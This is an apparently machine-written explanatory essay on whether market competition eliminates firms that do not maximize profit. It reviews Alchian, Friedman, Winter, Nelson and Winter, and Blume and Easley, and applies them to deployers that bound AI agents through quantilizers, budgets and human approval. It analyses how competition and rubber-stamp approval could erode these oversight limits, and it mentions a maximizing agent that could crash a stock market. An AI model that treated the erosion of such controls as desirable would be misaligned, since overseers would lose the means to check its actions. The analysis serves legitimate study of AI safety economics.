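# Market selection and bounded AI agents: does competition eliminate firms that do not maximize?

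## Profit, selection and bounded AI agents

The market selection hypothesis is the claim that competition removes firms that do not maximize profit, so that the firms still in business behave as if they did. Economists have argued over it since Alchian (1950) compared competition between firms to natural selection in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Milton Friedman used the comparison in 1953 to defend the standard assumption that firms maximize profit. The hypothesis is attractive because it requires few assumptions about managers. They may be ignorant, timid or pursuing other aims, and an economist can still predict prices and output as if they all maximized profit, provided that the firms that fall short have gone. Blume and Easley (2007) survey later models in *Market Competition and Selection* and conclude that the hypothesis holds in some economies and fails in others.

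The same reasoning may apply to AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions in pursuit of a goal. A deployer, meaning a firm or other organization that uses an agent in its business, can limit what the agent aims at or how far it may go in pursuing that aim, for instance to avoid expensive accidents. If those limits cost money, competition might remove the deployers that impose them, just as it supposedly removes firms that do not maximize profit.

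### Expected and realized profit

Profit is revenue minus cost. A firm that knew the outcome of every available action could maximize profit by choosing the most profitable one. Real firms face uncertainty, so each action has several possible profits, and "the most profitable action" has no definite meaning without a rule for ranking the actions. The usual rule ranks them by expected profit, which is the sum of each possible profit multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one product line has an equal chance of earning $300,000 or losing $200,000, while another earns $40,000 for certain. Their expected profits are $50,000 and $40,000, so a firm that maximizes expected profit picks the first.

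Realized profit is the profit a firm actually earns, and the firm uses it to pay wages and debts. Alchian took positive realized profit as the mark of a surviving firm. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, likewise said that survival requires positive profit, not maximum profit. In the example, a firm with $150,000 in the bank and no way to borrow has an even chance of ruin if it takes the gamble with the higher expected profit, while a rival that takes the safe $40,000 has no chance of ruin.

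### What selection requires

In *The Units of Selection* (1970), the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they do. He specified no mechanism of inheritance, so it can be cultural as well as genetic. For firms, the conditions become variation in practices, unequal growth, and the persistence or copying of those practices. A firm has no offspring, but if it reinvests its profits and keeps its practices, those practices come to govern a larger share of the market. In Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter's *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), firms carry decision rules from one period to the next, though they also search for better ones.

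Selection can occur without competition for scarce resources. Lewontin's example is a pair of bacterial strains in more nutrient broth than either can use. If one divides faster, its share rises. Likewise, two firms can both make money and expand while one steadily shrinks relative to the other. The speed of this change depends on the growth gap, the difference between their yearly growth rates. If one firm grows by 5 percent a year and another by 3 percent, the ratio of their sizes changes by a factor of 1.05/1.03, or about 1.019, each year. At that rate, the slower firm's size relative to the faster one takes about 120 years to fall to a tenth of its starting value. Biological selection can be far quicker. Lewontin cites an evening primrose in which one type of pollen has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over another, enough to cut the weaker gene's frequency to a tenth in 2.3 generations.

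A practice can disappear from a market through exit, when the firms that use it fail, or through imitation, when a firm survives but drops the practice and copies a rival. Blume and Easley describe two ways that losses lead to exit. A firm that finances itself from retained earnings (profit reinvested instead of paid out to the owners) eventually runs out of them, and a firm that needs outside money finds that investors refuse it. Exit depends on a firm's total profit, so a firm with a good location or a popular product may survive for years despite a poor choice of AI agent. Imitation can remove a single practice long before any firm goes bankrupt, but it depends on firms seeing what their rivals do and guessing correctly which part of it made the money.

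### Satisficers and quantilizers

A maximizing agent always picks the action that it scores highest on its objective, but the objective may leave out something its designers care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash. A bounded agent is one whose goal has a ceiling, or whose pursuit of the goal someone has deliberately limited.

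In Simon's account, a satisficer sets a threshold for how good an option ought to be, then searches and takes the first option it finds that scores at or above it. It gives no extra credit for exceeding the threshold. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows, for one model of this kind, that exploration never settles down if the threshold is too high.

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer. It starts from a base distribution of ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same job, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. *When to use quantilization* defines a q-quantilizer as one that ranks these actions by expected score and returns a random one from the top fraction q. A 0.1-quantilizer draws from the top tenth.

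Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The top tenth runs from 90 to 100, so a 0.1-quantilizer averages 95, while a maximizer gets 100. In general, a q-quantilizer averages 100(1 − q/2), so drawing from the top hundredth gives 99.5, and drawing from the whole distribution, which is plain imitation, gives 50. A satisficer with a threshold of 90 that meets actions in random order also averages 95, after looking at an average of ten actions. If new opportunities stretch the range to 0–200, however, the quantilizer averages 190, but the satisficer, with its threshold still at 90, averages only 145. Simon noted that people's aspirations rise when good options are plentiful and fall when they are not, and a satisficer that adjusted this way would lose less.

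The quantilizer gives up those five points but limits the expected hidden harm. It picks each action in the top tenth ten times as often as the base distribution does, and it never picks the others. So if actions carry harms that the objective leaves out, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the average harm of actions drawn from the base distribution. For a 0.01-quantilizer the multiple is 100. A maximizer has no such limit, because it always picks a single action, which may be the disastrous one.

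A quantilizer's guarantee depends heavily on the choice of base distribution. MIRI also reports that quantilizers do badly in repeated games, which is a problem in business, where an agent deals with the same suppliers and rivals repeatedly. *When to use quantilization* adds that quantilization gives the best guarantee only where hidden effects can be very bad but not very good. If the possible harm has a known limit, maximizing or plain imitation does better. If hidden effects have no limit in either direction, only imitation offers any guarantee.

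The figure of 95 also depends heavily on the even spread. If 999 of 1,000 equally likely actions have scores spread evenly between 0 and 100 and one scores 1,000, the top tenth averages about 104, while the maximizer gets 1,000. Scores are also not the same as money. Where returns are convex, meaning that payoffs rise faster than quality, a small shortfall in quality can greatly reduce the reward.

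Deployers can bound an agent more simply with a spending budget, a list of systems it may use, or a rule that a person must approve certain steps. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, suggests agents that ask the user before consequential actions, such as an expensive purchase, and agents that carry out only well-defined tasks with a fixed set of resources. An agent may still maximize within such rules. For example, a purchasing agent with a $500 limit can look for the best deal within that limit, and it counts as bounded because its deployer has deliberately ruled out spending more.

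### Limited aims, limited ability and the aims of the firm

Simon is also known for the idea of bounded rationality, which covers limits on what a decision-maker can know or compute. He connected it closely with satisficing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* quotes him on people who "satisfice because they have not the wits to maximize". A bounded agent has a limited goal, but it may be highly capable. A chess program that tries to win but cannot search to the end of the game has bounded rationality, while a far stronger program instructed to settle for a draw has a bounded goal. Faster computers let the weaker program search further but don't change the stronger program's instructions.

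The vocabulary of AI research makes it easy to confuse an agent of limited ability with an agent whose goal has a ceiling. *General agents contain world models* (2025) uses "bounded agent" for an agent of limited ability, defined by a maximum failure rate relative to an optimal agent on goals up to a certain complexity. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats resource budgets, escalation to human supervisors and decisions to stop as ways for an agent to cope with scarce resources. But a deployer could also set the same budget for safety, and would then keep it even if resources were unlimited. It is plausible that competition removes incompetent agents, but this is little evidence about whether it would remove a highly capable agent with a ceiling on its goal.

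A firm's aim can also differ from that of the agent it runs. Suppose that a maximizing agent brings in $100 a day but makes a mistake that costs $2,000 on one day in 200, for an expected profit of $90 a day. A bounded agent brings in $95 a day and makes the same mistake on one day in 2,000, for an expected profit of $94. A firm that maximizes expected profit will choose the bounded agent. Conversely, a firm can fail to maximize profit because its agent maximizes clicks or sales volume instead. So even if the market selection hypothesis is correct about firms, it doesn't settle which kind of agent survives.

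### The argument in five premises

With these terms in place, the case that competition will remove bounded AI agents runs as follows.

1. Some deployers use bounded agents and others use maximizing ones.
2. Deployers keep to these policies long enough for selection to act on them.
3. Bounding an agent lowers its deployer's profit.
4. Differences in profit decide which deployers grow and which fail.
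5. This process works faster than luck and changing conditions can undo it.

The conclusion is that bounded agents disappear from the market, by exit or by imitation, whatever the managers who chose them intended.

The first two premises supply two of Lewontin's conditions for selection, variation and persistence. Persistence is less obvious for software than for a factory, since a deployer can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. Quick changes make imitation easier, but they also mean that this year's profit may be a poor guide to the policy a firm will follow next year.

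The argument depends most on the claim about lower profit, the only one of its five premises that is specifically about AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* supports this claim for satisficers and quantilizers, which it expects to have "a significant performance cost". It also says that confining agents to well-defined tasks arguably gives up little value. Both are expert judgments, not measurements, and the paper acknowledges that most of the limited-optimization designs it discusses remain untested in frontier systems. If bounding an agent instead raises profit, the other four premises imply that the maximizing agents disappear.

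Even where bounding costs money, higher profits may not lead to faster growth. Owners may withdraw profits instead of reinvesting them, and a deployer that earns less than its rivals can stay open if it still covers its costs. If luck and changing conditions affect firms faster than selection does, bounded and maximizing agents will probably persist together, with their shares drifting from year to year.

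## From Alchian and Friedman to Nelson and Winter

The market selection hypothesis came out of a dispute about how managers set prices. In textbook theory, a firm expands output until the last unit adds as much to its costs (the marginal cost) as to its revenue. In 1939, as Levallois (2008) recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another*, Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that businessmen instead set prices by a simpler rule of thumb based on the full cost of production.

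Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $4,000 a month and spends $6 per unit on materials and labor. If it makes 1,000 units a month, the full cost is $10 each, and a manager who adds 10 percent charges $11. A manager who followed the textbook would ignore the $4,000, which doesn't change with output, and ask how many customers each price would attract. The two managers would arrive at the same price only by accident.

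Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup continued the dispute in 1946. As Alchian later summarized it, Lester rejected the theory because he argued that managers don't think in terms of marginal cost, while Machlup defended it by arguing that they do. Alchian thought both arguments irrelevant, because the makeup of an industry depends on which firms survive, whatever their managers think.

He also had reason to doubt that managers could maximize profit if they tried. In the late 1940s he worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded chiefly by the US Air Force, where he studied the labor used to build 22 types of wartime aircraft. Labor per plane fell as factories gained experience, and engineers used curves of this decline to predict costs. Alchian found that for a run of 1,000 planes the predictions were off by an average of 25 percent. A manager with estimates that rough can't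 tell which of two plans is cheaper when their costs differ by 5 percent.

### Alchian: positive profits and actual rivals

Alchian began with firms that have no foresight, to show how much selection could do on its own. In his analogy, thousands of travelers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one road has gasoline stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be a day later, although no traveler planned anything. If the stations move to another road, some of the travelers stranded there can start again, and the pattern of traffic changes even though no one has changed roads.

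The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose every manager in an industry tells an interviewer that higher wages had no effect on hiring. Firms that happen to use more machinery and fewer workers still gain a cost advantage and are more likely to survive, so the industry's average ratio of labor to capital falls. Alchian concluded that questionnaires of the kind then in use could not refute marginal analysis, because its prediction concerns the population of firms and can come true even if no single firm adjusts.

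Alchian argued that firms survive by making a positive profit, which they do by being better than their actual competitors. He compared competition to a race, which the fastest runner wins even when nobody is trying hard. He treated making a profit and outperforming competitors as the same standard, but a firm can meet one without meeting the other. Even the least efficient firm may make money in a booming market, and the most efficient may lose money when the market is glutted.

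Alchian's 1950 paper gives little support to Levallois's reading, in which it predicts that an industry will consist of maximizing firms given enough time. Alchian wrote that an economist "may be pushing his luck too far" in arguing that firms converge on the action they would have chosen with perfect foresight. In his account, how common a practice becomes depends on both the chance that somebody tries it and its chance of surviving once tried, so even a superb practice has no effect on the market if nobody tries it.

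Luck can also keep a firm going for a long time. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the player who won the first toss loses the lead. Alchian reported that a hundred-odd pairs would still be playing after ten years, and a dozen or so after a thousand. The standard formula gives somewhat fewer, about 80 and 8. The game involves no skill, so a firm's long life is weak evidence of good management unless one also knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

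### Imitation and trial and error

Alchian then reintroduced purposeful behavior. Managers who cannot work out the best action can still see which firms are doing well and copy whatever those firms have in common. He explained conventional markups, standard accounting ratios and "proper" advertising budgets as codified imitations of past success. Copying also spares managers decisions that would be inexcusable if they went wrong.

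Imitation produces new practices as well as spreading old ones. A firm that copies a rival badly may end up with a feature the rival lacks, and if that feature is profitable, others will copy it. A deployer could copy a successful rival's purchasing agent but leave out the spending limit because it didn't know there was one. It could also copy a limit that contributed nothing to the rival's success.

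Alchian was less hopeful about trial and error. He compared the individual firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks. The grasshopper can climb to the top of the rock it is on, but it may have to go down before it can reach the top of the mound. For trial and error to lead to the best action, a firm must be able to tell whether each trial succeeded, and it must be able to reach that action without its results getting worse along the way. He thought the evidence was overwhelmingly against both conditions. If the environment keeps changing, the firm can't compare this year's action with last year's, because the results also differ for other reasons, and it learns only whether it is still in business.

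This matters for small differences in profit, such as those that limits on an AI agent might cause. If a deployer loosened its agent's limits and saw profit rise by 2 percent in a year when demand rose by 10 percent, it would learn almost nothing about how the limits affected profit, and rivals watching from outside would learn even less.

### Enke and Friedman

Stephen Enke, the colleague who had urged Alchian to write up the argument, drew a stronger conclusion from it in 1951. Blume and Easley quote his claim that where firms compete actively, rather than operate as isolated monopolies, natural selection tends in the long run to leave only those that have come close to their best possible position, by luck or skill. Enke concluded that economists can then predict an industry's behavior as if every firm knew how to maximize long-run profit.

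Competition probably eliminates weaker firms by lowering the price. Take three firms whose costs per unit, including the return their owners require, are $50, $52 and $58. At a market price of $60, all three pass Alchian's test of positive profit and survive. If the lowest-cost firm expands until the price falls to $51, only that firm can survive. Intense competition thus makes the same test stricter. But the price falls only toward the cost of the best firm in the market, which may not use the best possible method. If a method with a unit cost of $45 exists but no firm has tried it, the $50 firm survives. Enke's conclusion therefore requires enough variety among firms, or enough new entrants, for some firm to come near the optimum.

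Friedman used selection differently in a 1953 essay on the method of economics. He held that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic if its predictions are accurate enough for the purpose. An expert billiard player has never seen the equations of motion, but he makes shots as if he had solved them, so the equations predict his shots well. Likewise, firms may behave as if they had calculated the most profitable course.

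Selection was one reason Friedman believed that firms act as if they maximize profits. A business whose conduct happens to match profit maximization prospers and acquires the means to expand, while one whose conduct doesn't match loses resources and can survive only if outsiders keep supplying more. He thought it made no difference whether the conduct came from calculation, habit or chance. He accepted the maximization hypothesis because it "summarizes appropriately the conditions for survival", a phrase Blume and Easley quote. He gave even more weight to the fact that the hypothesis's predictions had not failed, though he admitted that this record was hard to document.

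The three economists drew different conclusions from the same comparison with biology. Alchian predicted which way an industry would move when conditions changed. Enke predicted where it would end up if competition was intense. Friedman argued that economists could assume maximization from the start "under a wide range of circumstances", which he did not specify.

### Winter's critique

Sidney Winter wrote his doctoral dissertation on Friedman's claim and published it as *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm* (Winter, 1964). In *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research* (Winter, 2016), he recalls that he built simple models of an evolving industry and found that Friedman's conclusion depended on assumptions about several issues Friedman had not mentioned, including whether a firm's behavior persists and whether profitable firms expand.

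The objection about persistence is that a firm that happens to act optimally today gains nothing from it tomorrow unless it still follows the rule that produced the action. Friedman treated habit and chance as interchangeable, but they lead to opposite results. Suppose an industry has ten possible pricing rules, one of which is best. Firms grow by 10 percent in a year when they use the best rule and by 5 percent in any other year, and firms using the best rule start with a tenth of the industry's capital.

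If every firm keeps its rule forever, the best rule's share rises toward 100 percent. The share stays at 10 percent if every firm picks a rule at random each year, because the firms that chose well last year are now larger but no more likely than others to choose well again. Between these cases, the share depends heavily on how often firms change rules. If 1 percent of firms pick a new rule at random each year, the best rule's share levels off at about 81 percent. If 25 percent do, it levels off at about 11 percent.

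Profitable firms do not necessarily expand. A consulting firm with two partners may earn a higher return than any rival and never hire a third person, because the partners like the firm as it is. Its practices then stay at the same small scale, however profitable they are. Friedman mentioned outside money only as a way to keep a failing business alive, but investors can also pay for a firm with mediocre returns to double in size.

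In his 2016 essay, Winter compares the assumption of maximization to an engineering approximation, which can work well in one setting and still be a poor general theory. In his view, a good theory of the firm would explain when profit maximization is a reasonable working assumption.

Hodgson's *Optimisation and Evolution* (1994) returned to the exchange between Friedman and Winter because Friedman's essay was still widely quoted and Winter's reply was much less well known. Hodgson used later evolutionary theory to examine both, including the conditions under which Winter thought selection could favor maximizers. He also extended the critique by asking what maximizing behavior means in an evolutionary setting, and argued that the answer is not straightforward.

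A firm that cuts its prices in a price war gives up profit this year and gains customers for later years. It may still be maximizing its growth, or the value of its profits over a decade. If growth decides which firms come to dominate, selection favors whatever behavior makes firms grow, and an economist who calls that behavior "maximizing" after the fact has predicted nothing. The hypothesis that surviving firms maximize is testable only if economists specify in advance what those firms are supposed to maximize.

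### Routines, search and investment

Alchian never explained why a firm keeps behaving the same way over time. Levallois notes that Edith Penrose, and later Winter and Hodgson, considered this omission a serious weakness. Richard Nelson and Winter explained this persistence by routines, which are repeated patterns of behavior such as ways of setting prices, ordering stock or choosing research projects.

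Nelson and Winter took much of the idea from Richard Cyert, James March and Herbert Simon, who had studied decision-making in firms at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Research there indicated that large companies set prices and output through standard procedures and local bargaining, rather than by weighing all the alternatives in each case. Winter adds that this may be good management, since executives who want profit can reasonably leave daily operations to routine while they attend to something else.

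The model in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* goes through a cycle:

1. Each firm begins a period with some capital and a set of routines, which determine what it produces and how.
2. The firms sell their output at the market price, and each makes a profit or a loss.
3. A firm with satisfactory results keeps its routines. A firm with poor results searches for better ones, by modifying its own methods or by copying another firm.
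4. Profitable firms invest their retained earnings in more capital, and firms with losses shrink.
5. The next period begins with the new capital and the new routines.

Chance enters mainly through search, so the industry follows a Markov process, in which its state in one period determines only the probabilities of its possible states in the next. Nelson and Winter simulated such processes to study long-run growth, competition in innovation and responses to changes in input prices.

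A firm that searches only when its results are poor is a satisficer in Simon's sense. If it earns a comfortable profit, it does not look for a better routine, even when one is easy to find. Competition in this model therefore moves capital toward the more profitable routines and also, by pushing down profits, forces satisfied firms to start searching.

### The share equation

Leave search aside for a moment and suppose that each firm keeps its routine. Let Kᵢ be the capital of firm i and rᵢ its profit rate, meaning its yearly profit per dollar of capital after replacing worn-out equipment. If the firm reinvests all its profit and raises no outside money, its capital grows at that rate:

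dKᵢ/dt = rᵢKᵢ

Let K be the capital of the whole industry and sᵢ = Kᵢ/K the firm's share of it. Adding up all the firms gives dK/dt = r̄K, where r̄ is the average profit rate, with each firm weighted by its share. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus that of its bottom, so the share grows at the rate rᵢ − r̄. In full:

dsᵢ/dt = sᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)

A firm gains share when its profit rate is above the industry average and loses share when it is below. Suppose two deployers each have half of a market, and one earns 12 percent on its capital while the other earns 8 percent. The average is 10 percent, so the more profitable one gains share at 0.5 × 2, or 1 percentage point a year. Once it has 90 percent of the market, its own profit rate has pulled the average up to 11.6 percent, so its gain has slowed to 0.36 points a year.

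The equation reflects Alchian's point about actual rivals, since only the gap between a firm's profit rate and the average matters. A firm earning 3 percent gains share in an industry that averages 2 percent and loses it in one that averages 4 percent. If the profit rates stay fixed, the average profit rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of profit rates across firms, again weighted by size. In the example with equal shares, that is 0.04 percentage points a year. When every firm earns the same rate, the variance is zero and selection stops. Levallois traces this idea in Alchian's thinking to the statistician Ronald Fisher, whose theorem on natural selection says that evolution stops when a population has no differences in fitness left.

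Winter's point about expansion is just as easy to include. If firm i reinvests only a fraction bᵢ of its profit, its growth rate is bᵢrᵢ, which replaces rᵢ throughout. A deployer that earns 12 percent a year and pays out half of it grows by 6 percent, more slowly than a rival that earns 8 percent and reinvests all of it.

### When maximizers win, and when the ranking changes

In Nelson and Winter's simple case, prices are fixed and every firm has access to the same technology. If profit also rises in proportion to capital, a firm's profit rate depends only on its routine, not on its size or its rivals' behavior. The same routine therefore always has the highest profit rate, and a firm that uses it earns an above-average rate as long as any other routine survives. If firms reinvest equal fractions of their profits, that firm's share grows toward 100 percent. Blume and Easley describe this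 as a case with a "uniformly most fit firm", and in its long-run steady state Friedman's assumption is correct.

The assumption that firms maximize can still be badly wrong while selection is under way, when firms using worse routines hold much of the industry's capital. The simple case also requires that some firm has already found the best routine.

Both restrictions matter a lot. Shared technology means firms differ only in how well they choose from the same list of methods. Winter now regards this treatment of the firm's options as the deepest problem in the conventional theory, deeper than its assumption about motives, because what a firm knows how to do comes from its history. Two deployers that rent the same AI model may have very different options if one has ten years of clean customer records and the other has only paper records.

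When prices are fixed, successful firms can grow without changing the conditions that made them successful. Nelson and Winter warned that when prices can move, the ranking of rules by profit may change with market conditions. Suppose that some deployers use an agent that accepts every order and others use one that turns down the largest orders. When the market price is high, large orders are profitable, and deployers that accept everything earn 14 percent while the others earn 10 percent. As the deployers that accept everything expand, the price falls and large orders begin to lose money. By the time these deployers own the whole market, they earn 5 percent, and a deployer that turned down the largest orders would earn 7 percent.

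If both profit rates fall in a straight line between those points, they meet at 8 percent when deployers that accept everything hold two-thirds of the capital. Their share rises when it is below two-thirds and falls when it is above, so the market settles there with both kinds of agent still in it. An observer who measured profits early on would have predicted that the more cautious agent would disappear. A deployer that could switch between the two policies as prices moved would gain during that period, but once prices settled it would earn the same 8 percent as everyone else.

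Nelson and Winter gave the warning but did not work out its consequences for a whole economy. Tjalling Koopmans had already objected in 1957 that economists who rely on a selection process should model the process itself. Blume and Easley later modeled it.

### A market in which every agent is bounded

The differences between these versions are clearer in a market where every deployer uses a bounded agent. Suppose the deployers process insurance claims at a cost of $100 each, including the return their owners require and the wage of a person who approves large payments. Suppose also, for the sake of argument, that a maximizing agent working without approval could process a claim for $96, including the cost of its mistakes.

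On Alchian's account, the deployers survive because they cover their costs. How they would compare with a maximizing rival doesn't matter when none exists. If some have cheaper approval procedures than others, selection will favor the cheaper ones, but this gives no reason for approval to disappear. That changes when a maximizing rival appears, because it earns an extra $4 per claim and every other deployer's relative position worsens, even though none of them has changed what it does.

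How long the market stays as it is therefore depends on how likely someone is to try a maximizing agent. An entrant might do so deliberately, or a careless imitator might do so by accident if it copies the software but skips the approval step. If no one can try one, for instance because all available models have the limits built in, then under Alchian's account the bounded agents can stay indefinitely.

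In Enke's version, competition also lowers the price. While every agent is bounded, intense competition pushes the price down to $100 and removes any deployer whose costs are $101. The price can't stay at $96, because nobody can handle claims at that cost. Once a maximizing rival enters and can serve the whole market, the price can fall toward $96, and the bounded deployers then lose up to $4 on each claim. A deployer with a local monopoly would not face this pressure, and it could keep its approval step even after better methods appear elsewhere.

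Friedman's version does worst on this test. An economist who assumed maximization would predict a price of $96 when the actual price is $100. Friedman could accept that 4 percent error for many purposes. But suppose that wages rise and human approval costs $1 more per claim. The maximizing firms of the theory employ no approvers, so the economist predicts no change in price, while the actual price rises to $101. Alchian had warned that confidence in the predicted effects of a tax or a minimum wage depends on how close firms were to the optimum beforehand. By Friedman's own standard, such a failed prediction would count against the assumption of maximization.

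In the Nelson and Winter model, market shares do not change if all the deployers earn the same return, because the variance in profit rates is zero. Managers start searching for a better routine when profits fall below what they will accept, for example because the price of computing jumps. If they copy a rival, they get another bounded agent, because all their rivals use one. If they change their own routines instead, they might raise the payment threshold for approval, and then raise it again.

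Unlike the other versions, this version of the model predicts that deployers will loosen the limits on their agents after bad years and mostly leave those limits unchanged in good ones. One could test this by comparing changes in permission settings with earlier profits.

### What counts as a routine for an AI deployer

Selection among deployers needs something that lasts from year to year and that other firms can copy. The obvious candidates are the model, the prompt (the deployer's written instructions to the model) and the permission policy, which determines what the agent may do without asking.

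Winter distinguishes a nominal routine, a written description of how to do something, from the true routine, the pattern of behavior that actually recurs. Prompts and permission policies are nominal routines. The firm's profit or loss comes from the true routine, which is what the agent and the people around it repeatedly do.

Suppose two firms have the same written rule that a person must approve every payment above $500. In one firm the approver reads the invoices, while in the other the approver clicks "yes" two hundred times a day. The second firm saves the time spent reading, but it has in practice stopped limiting its agent. A rival that copies the written rule can't tell which of these practices it will end up with.

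Psychology gives some reason to expect drift toward the second firm. Winter quotes the psychologists John Bargh and Tanya Chartrand, who argue that mental processes become automatic when people use them frequently and consistently in the same circumstances, whether or not they mean to form a habit. Approving routine payments closely fits that description. Even without a competitor, a written policy could thus remain in place for years while people gradually stopped following it. An observer who counted written policies would miss the change.

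Some parts of the package are easier to copy than others. A model is a file that its developer can copy perfectly. A deployer can also copy a prompt word for word to every branch in an afternoon, whereas a manager opening a second factory has to train new workers and hope that they pick up the habits of workers at the first. Rival firms have more trouble copying a prompt, because they see its results but seldom its text. The approver's judgment may be the hardest part to copy, since it includes knowledge that people use but cannot write down.

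Exact copies of a model don't guarantee that a firm's behavior will persist either. If a deployer rents its model, the developer may replace it with a new version that responds differently to the same prompt. If the change affects profit at random, the deployer resembles one of the firms that picked a new pricing rule by chance, and its past success is little guide to its future success. In that example, nearly all of the effect of selection disappeared when a quarter of the firms changed their rules each year.

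Sharing a model also removes variation. If a hundred deployers rent the same model, its built-in limits affect them all alike, so differences in profit among them can't select for or against those limits. Competition among the deployers can act only on what they control, such as prompts, permissions and the attention of the people who approve the agent's work. It can select against the model's limits only if deployers can switch to another developer's model or a firm using a different model enters their market.

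## Blume and Easley on when profit maximizers win

The market selection hypothesis contains two claims that economists have often treated as one. The first is that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit. The second is that in the long run a market behaves as if it contained only maximizing firms, so its prices and output are the ones textbook theory predicts. The first can be true while the second is false, because a market made up entirely of maximizers may still have too much capital in some firms and too little in others.

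Koopmans objected to the second claim in 1957. If economists believe in profit maximization because firms that depart from it suffer for it, he wrote, "we should postulate that basis itself and not the profit maximization which it implies". An economist who assumes maximization and leaves out the selection process has no way to check whether that process ever leads to maximization.

Blume and Easley (2002), in *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, modeled the process to examine both claims. They found that if firms grow only from their own profits, the first claim holds under fairly reasonable conditions, but the second can fail even then.

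### Firms that grow from their own profits

In the model, workers supply inputs and can't save or borrow, and each capitalist owns one firm. Each period, the owner receives the firm's revenue, spends part of it on consumption and uses the rest to buy inputs, which become goods for sale one period later. Owners can't borrow or invest in other firms. There is no uncertainty, and everyone forecasts prices correctly.

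A maximizer gets as much revenue as its technology allows from the money it has to spend on inputs. Other firms may follow any feasible decision rule.

In the share equation, the fraction of profit a firm reinvests was given. Here the owner chooses it, and the choice depends on the owner's discount factor, a number below one that measures how much the owner values next year's money relative to this year's. An owner with a discount factor of 0.95 values a dollar next year at 95 cents now, other things equal.

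Let β be the discount factor and R the gross return on the last dollar invested, meaning the revenue that this dollar brings in a year later. An owner who plans well is indifferent between spending one more dollar today and leaving it in the firm, so that

value of a dollar spent today = βR × value of a dollar spent next year

If an owner's βR is below 1, the value to them of an extra dollar of spending rises each year, which means they spend less and less. Suppose owner k's βR is persistently lower than owner h's. The value of an extra dollar to k then rises without limit relative to its value to h. Because h can't consume more than the whole economy produces, the value of an extra dollar to h can't approach zero. The value to k must therefore rise without limit, so k's consumption shrinks toward zero.

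This is the reasoning behind Theorem 3.1. If the running product of the yearly ratios of k's βR to h's goes to zero, so do k's consumption and the share of the economy's capital in k's firm. Apart from the discount factor, the owners' tastes make no difference, provided each would find it unbearable to consume nothing.

### A patient owner can beat a better firm

Suppose that a maximizer earns a gross return of 1.10 and its owner has a discount factor of 0.90. A rival earns 1.06, perhaps because it limits its AI agent, but its owner has a discount factor of 0.95. The return times the discount factor is 0.99 for the maximizer and 1.007 for the rival, so the maximizer loses.

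A profit maximizer can shrink relative to a rival that earns a lower return if the rival's owner reinvests more. In their numerical examples, Blume and Easley use preferences under which an owner always reinvests a fraction of revenue equal to the discount factor. If both firms begin with revenue of $1 million, the maximizer's owner takes out $100,000 and reinvests $900,000, which brings in $990,000 a year later. The rival's owner takes out $50,000 and reinvests $950,000, which brings in $1,007,000. At these rates, the maximizer falls to a tenth of its rival's size in about 135 years. Returns would probably change as the rival filled the market, but if both firms' returns changed in the same proportion, the result would not change.

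The rival in this example could let its return fall to about 1.042 before it began to lose ground to the maximizer, so its owner's patience can make up for almost 6 percentage points of forgone return. If the discount factors are equal, the maximizer wins however small the gap in returns is, as long as the gap lasts. With the returns in this example, the rival would then be a tenth of the maximizer's size after about 62 years.

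When discount factors are equal, a maximizer eventually displaces its rival if it never does worse at the market's prices and does better by some fixed proportion infinitely often. A bounded agent that matched its rival in nine years out of ten and earned 2 percent less in the tenth would still disappear, though it would take more than a thousand years to shrink to a tenth of its rival's size. The theorem describes the long-run outcome, which may be of little interest if the market changes completely in the meantime.

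Blume and Easley also describe a case in which neither of two firms can disappear, however badly it is run. Each firm is the only producer of some good, and their owners are equally patient. If one firm shrank toward nothing, its product would become so scarce that the price, and with it the firm's return, would rise without limit. This result supports the exception Enke had made for isolated monopolies.

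### The assumption of concave revenue

Theorem 3.1 concerns the return on the last dollar invested, because that is what an owner considers when deciding whether to leave another dollar in the firm. Economists usually observe a firm's average return. For a maximizer in this model the two returns are equal, since doubling the inputs doubles the output, but for other firms they can differ.

A badly run firm might get back only 90 cents on each of its first million dollars and $1.20 on each dollar after that. With $2 million invested, its revenue is $2.1 million, an average return of 1.05. That is lower than the return of a maximizer earning 1.10, but the badly run firm's owner has good reason to keep expanding, because the owner is comparing consumption today with a return of 1.20 on the next dollar invested. Past $3 million, the firm's average return also exceeds the maximizer's.

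The theorem's corollaries exclude such firms by assuming that revenue is concave in investment, meaning each additional dollar brings in no more than the one before. A firm's last dollar then never earns more than its average dollar, so a lower average return does imply a lower marginal return. The assumption is reasonable for a firm that does its easiest work first, but it fails when returns are convex, as they may be where a slightly better product takes most of the sales.

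### A market of maximizers that never settles

For the second claim, Blume and Easley assumed equal discount factors and at least one maximizer for every available technology. They proved that if such a market settles into a stable state, that state is the efficient one of textbook theory, though the market may never settle.

Their Example 5.1 has two firms, both maximizers, and two goods, x and y. From one unit of input, firm 1 makes 1 unit of x and 0.1 of y, while firm 2 makes 0.001 of x and 1 of y. A parameter measures how readily consumers replace one good with the other. The more negative it is, the more they want the two in fixed proportions, like tires and wheels. When the parameter is above −1.49, the market converges to the efficient state. Below −1.49, it cycles every two periods, and below about −2.22, every four. At sufficiently negative values, the market becomes chaotic, and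 firm 1's share of the capital ranges from about 20 percent to almost 100 percent.

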